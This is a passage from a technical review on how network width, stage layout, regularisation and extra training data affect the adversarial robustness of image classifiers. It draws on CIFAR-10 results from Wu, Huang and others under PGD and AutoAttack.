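The experiments on robust accuracy use adversarial training and networks much deeper than two layers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made an influential case for large networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the input by a small step to raise the loss, moving it back into the allowed ball whenever a step leaves it. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified 89% of MNIST test images and 46% of CIFAR-10 test images. They concluded that resisting strong attacks requires far more capacity than classifying unaltered images, because the decision boundary has to be more complicated.

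Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, examined the role of width more closely using WideResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network. A widen factor sets the network's width by multiplying the number of channels (the convolutional counterpart of hidden units) in most layers. Raising the factor from 1 to 10 multiplies the number of parameters by about 100. They used CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and tested robustness with a 20-step PGD attack.

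Besides robust accuracy, Wu and colleagues measured perturbation stability, the share of images on which no allowed change alters the network's answer, right or wrong. A network that gives every image the same label has a perturbation stability of 100%. (Zhu and colleagues use the same term for their sensitivity measure, where a larger value is worse.)

The training method, TRADES, minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty on predictions that change under attack. The table compares λ = 6, the value suggested in the original TRADES paper, with the λ that gave each network its highest robust accuracy.

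| Widen factor | Robust accuracy at λ = 6 | Stability at λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust accuracy at best λ | Stability at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.81% | 69.33% | 9 | 48.01% | 71.92% |
| 5 | 54.45% | 68.27% | 12 | 55.61% | 72.00% |
| 10 | 54.18% | 67.25% | 18 | 56.43% | 72.04% |

At λ = 6, raising the widen factor from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on unaltered images from 76.26% to 84.90% and lowered stability by about two points, but robust accuracy rose by more than six points. Between factors 5 and 10 it fell by 0.27 points, which is less than the spread of ±0.39 across three runs of the widest network. So even with λ fixed, there is only weak evidence that extra width did any harm overall.

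When λ was tuned separately for each width, robust accuracy rose with each increase in width, and stability was almost exactly 72% for all three networks. The widest network was also the most accurate on unaltered images, at 82.21% compared with 73.78% for the narrowest. Plain adversarial training also worked best with stronger regularization at larger widths, but its stability at the best setting fell from 70.34% to 65.71% as the widen factor rose from 1 to 10.

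Tuning λ on a wide network is expensive, since trying six values on the widest one took 192 hours of GPU time. Wu and colleagues propose a cheaper method called Width Adjusted Regularization:

1. Find the best λ for a narrow network.
2. Record the ratio of its ordinary loss to its stability penalty at the end of training.
3. While training the wide network, keep adjusting λ to hold the ratio near that value.

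This gave the widest network a robust accuracy of 56.46% in 50 GPU hours, including the tuning of the narrow network.

Wu and colleagues explain the lower stability of wide networks with a theorem about the kernel regime. For a network with H layers of width m, the slope of the loss is at most of order √(mH). This upper bound grows with width, but that does not show that the slope itself grows. Wu and colleagues also measured steeper losses in the wider networks during training. Zhu and colleagues derive a bound for average sensitivity that levels off as m increases.

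### Where to add width

Some layers matter more than others, and widening every layer at once hides this. A WideResNet has three stages, groups of layers that work at successively lower image resolution. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the stages separately, starting from a WideResNet-34 with widen factor 10. They used the same dataset and radius as Wu and colleagues, and again tested with 20-step PGD.

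The experiments began with 125 combinations of stage depths. The original network, with about 46 million parameters, ranked 45th in robustness. The most robust network had half as many parameters and one block of layers in its last stage. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy differed by up to about 6 points, depending on how the layers were distributed across the stages.

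The results for width were similar. Narrowing either of the first two stages made the network less robust. Lowering the widen factor of the last stage from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy from about 52% to about 55% and left the network with only 17 million parameters. Huang and colleagues then scaled the width of this network up and down.

| Width relative to the reshaped network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
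|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 0.5 | 4.27 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 1 | 17.05 | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 1.5 | 38.33 | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2 | 68.12 | 88.12% | 55.35% |

Doubling the width from 0.25 to 0.5 added more than three points of robust accuracy, but doubling it from 1 to 2 added only 0.36 points. A standard WideResNet-34 with 66 million parameters reached 53.09%, less than the reshaped network with 4.27 million. Parameter count therefore predicts robustness poorly, even within one type of architecture.

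Huang and colleagues explain the result by a trade-off between capacity and slope. For networks with random weights, they prove an upper bound on L that increases with the width of every layer. In the trained networks they measured, however, narrowing the first stage reduced the slope of that stage but not of the whole network. Narrowing the second stage reduced the overall slope without improving robust accuracy. A smaller slope helped only when the network kept enough capacity in its early layers.

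They present reshaping as an alternative to the stronger regularization of Wu and colleagues. Both changes make a wide network more stable, so their benefits may overlap.

*RobArch* (2023) found a similar pattern in networks based on ResNet-50, which has four stages. Robustness improved when depth increased over the first three stages and the last stage was much shallower. But combining the settings that worked best individually did not produce the best network, so these rules may not carry over to other designs.

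These experiments don't show how wide a two-layer network must be to be robust. A two-layer network has only one hidden layer, so it has no early or late hidden layers to compare. In a WideResNet, widening a layer also changes the input to the next layer. The experiments do show that a large deep network can be less robust than a smaller one trained with the same method, and in that case the larger network's robustness isn't limited by its being too small.

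### Stronger attacks and more data

Robust accuracy measured with one attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the bound may be looser for wide networks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that networks with wider layers resisted gradient-based attacks better because their gradients were smaller, but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small harmful change to the input. The paper concludes that extra capacity had not made the networks truly more robust.

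The gradient of the loss can be small just because the score is large. If the score of a correctly classified input exceeds about 17, software that uses 32-bit numbers can round the gradient of the logarithmic loss to exactly zero. An attack that follows this gradient then cannot change the input, however close the input is to the decision boundary.

AutoAttack reduces this problem by combining four different attacks, one of which does not use gradients. Some of the reported gains are smaller under AutoAttack. The reshaped network of Huang and colleagues, with 68 million parameters, beat the standard one of similar size by 2.26 points against PGD but by 0.85 points against AutoAttack. Across all seven comparisons on CIFAR-10, which include other architectures and training methods, reshaping added between 0.2 and 1.6 points under AutoAttack.

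The choice of when to stop training can matter more than this. The standard network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.18% at its best point during training to 46.06% at the end. Wu and colleagues found that such late declines come mostly from falling stability rather than falling accuracy on unaltered images.

Extra training data had a larger effect than either width or shape. With 500,000 additional images and a training method designed to use them, the standard network of Huang and colleagues reached 60.96% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.83% at best without them. Wu and colleagues also used additional images, and doubling the widen factor of a 28-layer network from 10 to 20 raised its score by less than two points, from 60.02% to 61.84%.

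*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) applied PGD training to easier data, several altered versions of MNIST. Beyond a certain point, neither a larger network nor a larger training set seemed to improve robustness.

All these CIFAR-10 scores have since been surpassed. The best model in Bunzel's 2026 review reaches 75.28% at the same radius, compared with 46% for Mądry and colleagues in 2017. Training data and methods changed along with network size, so the increase does not measure the effect of width.
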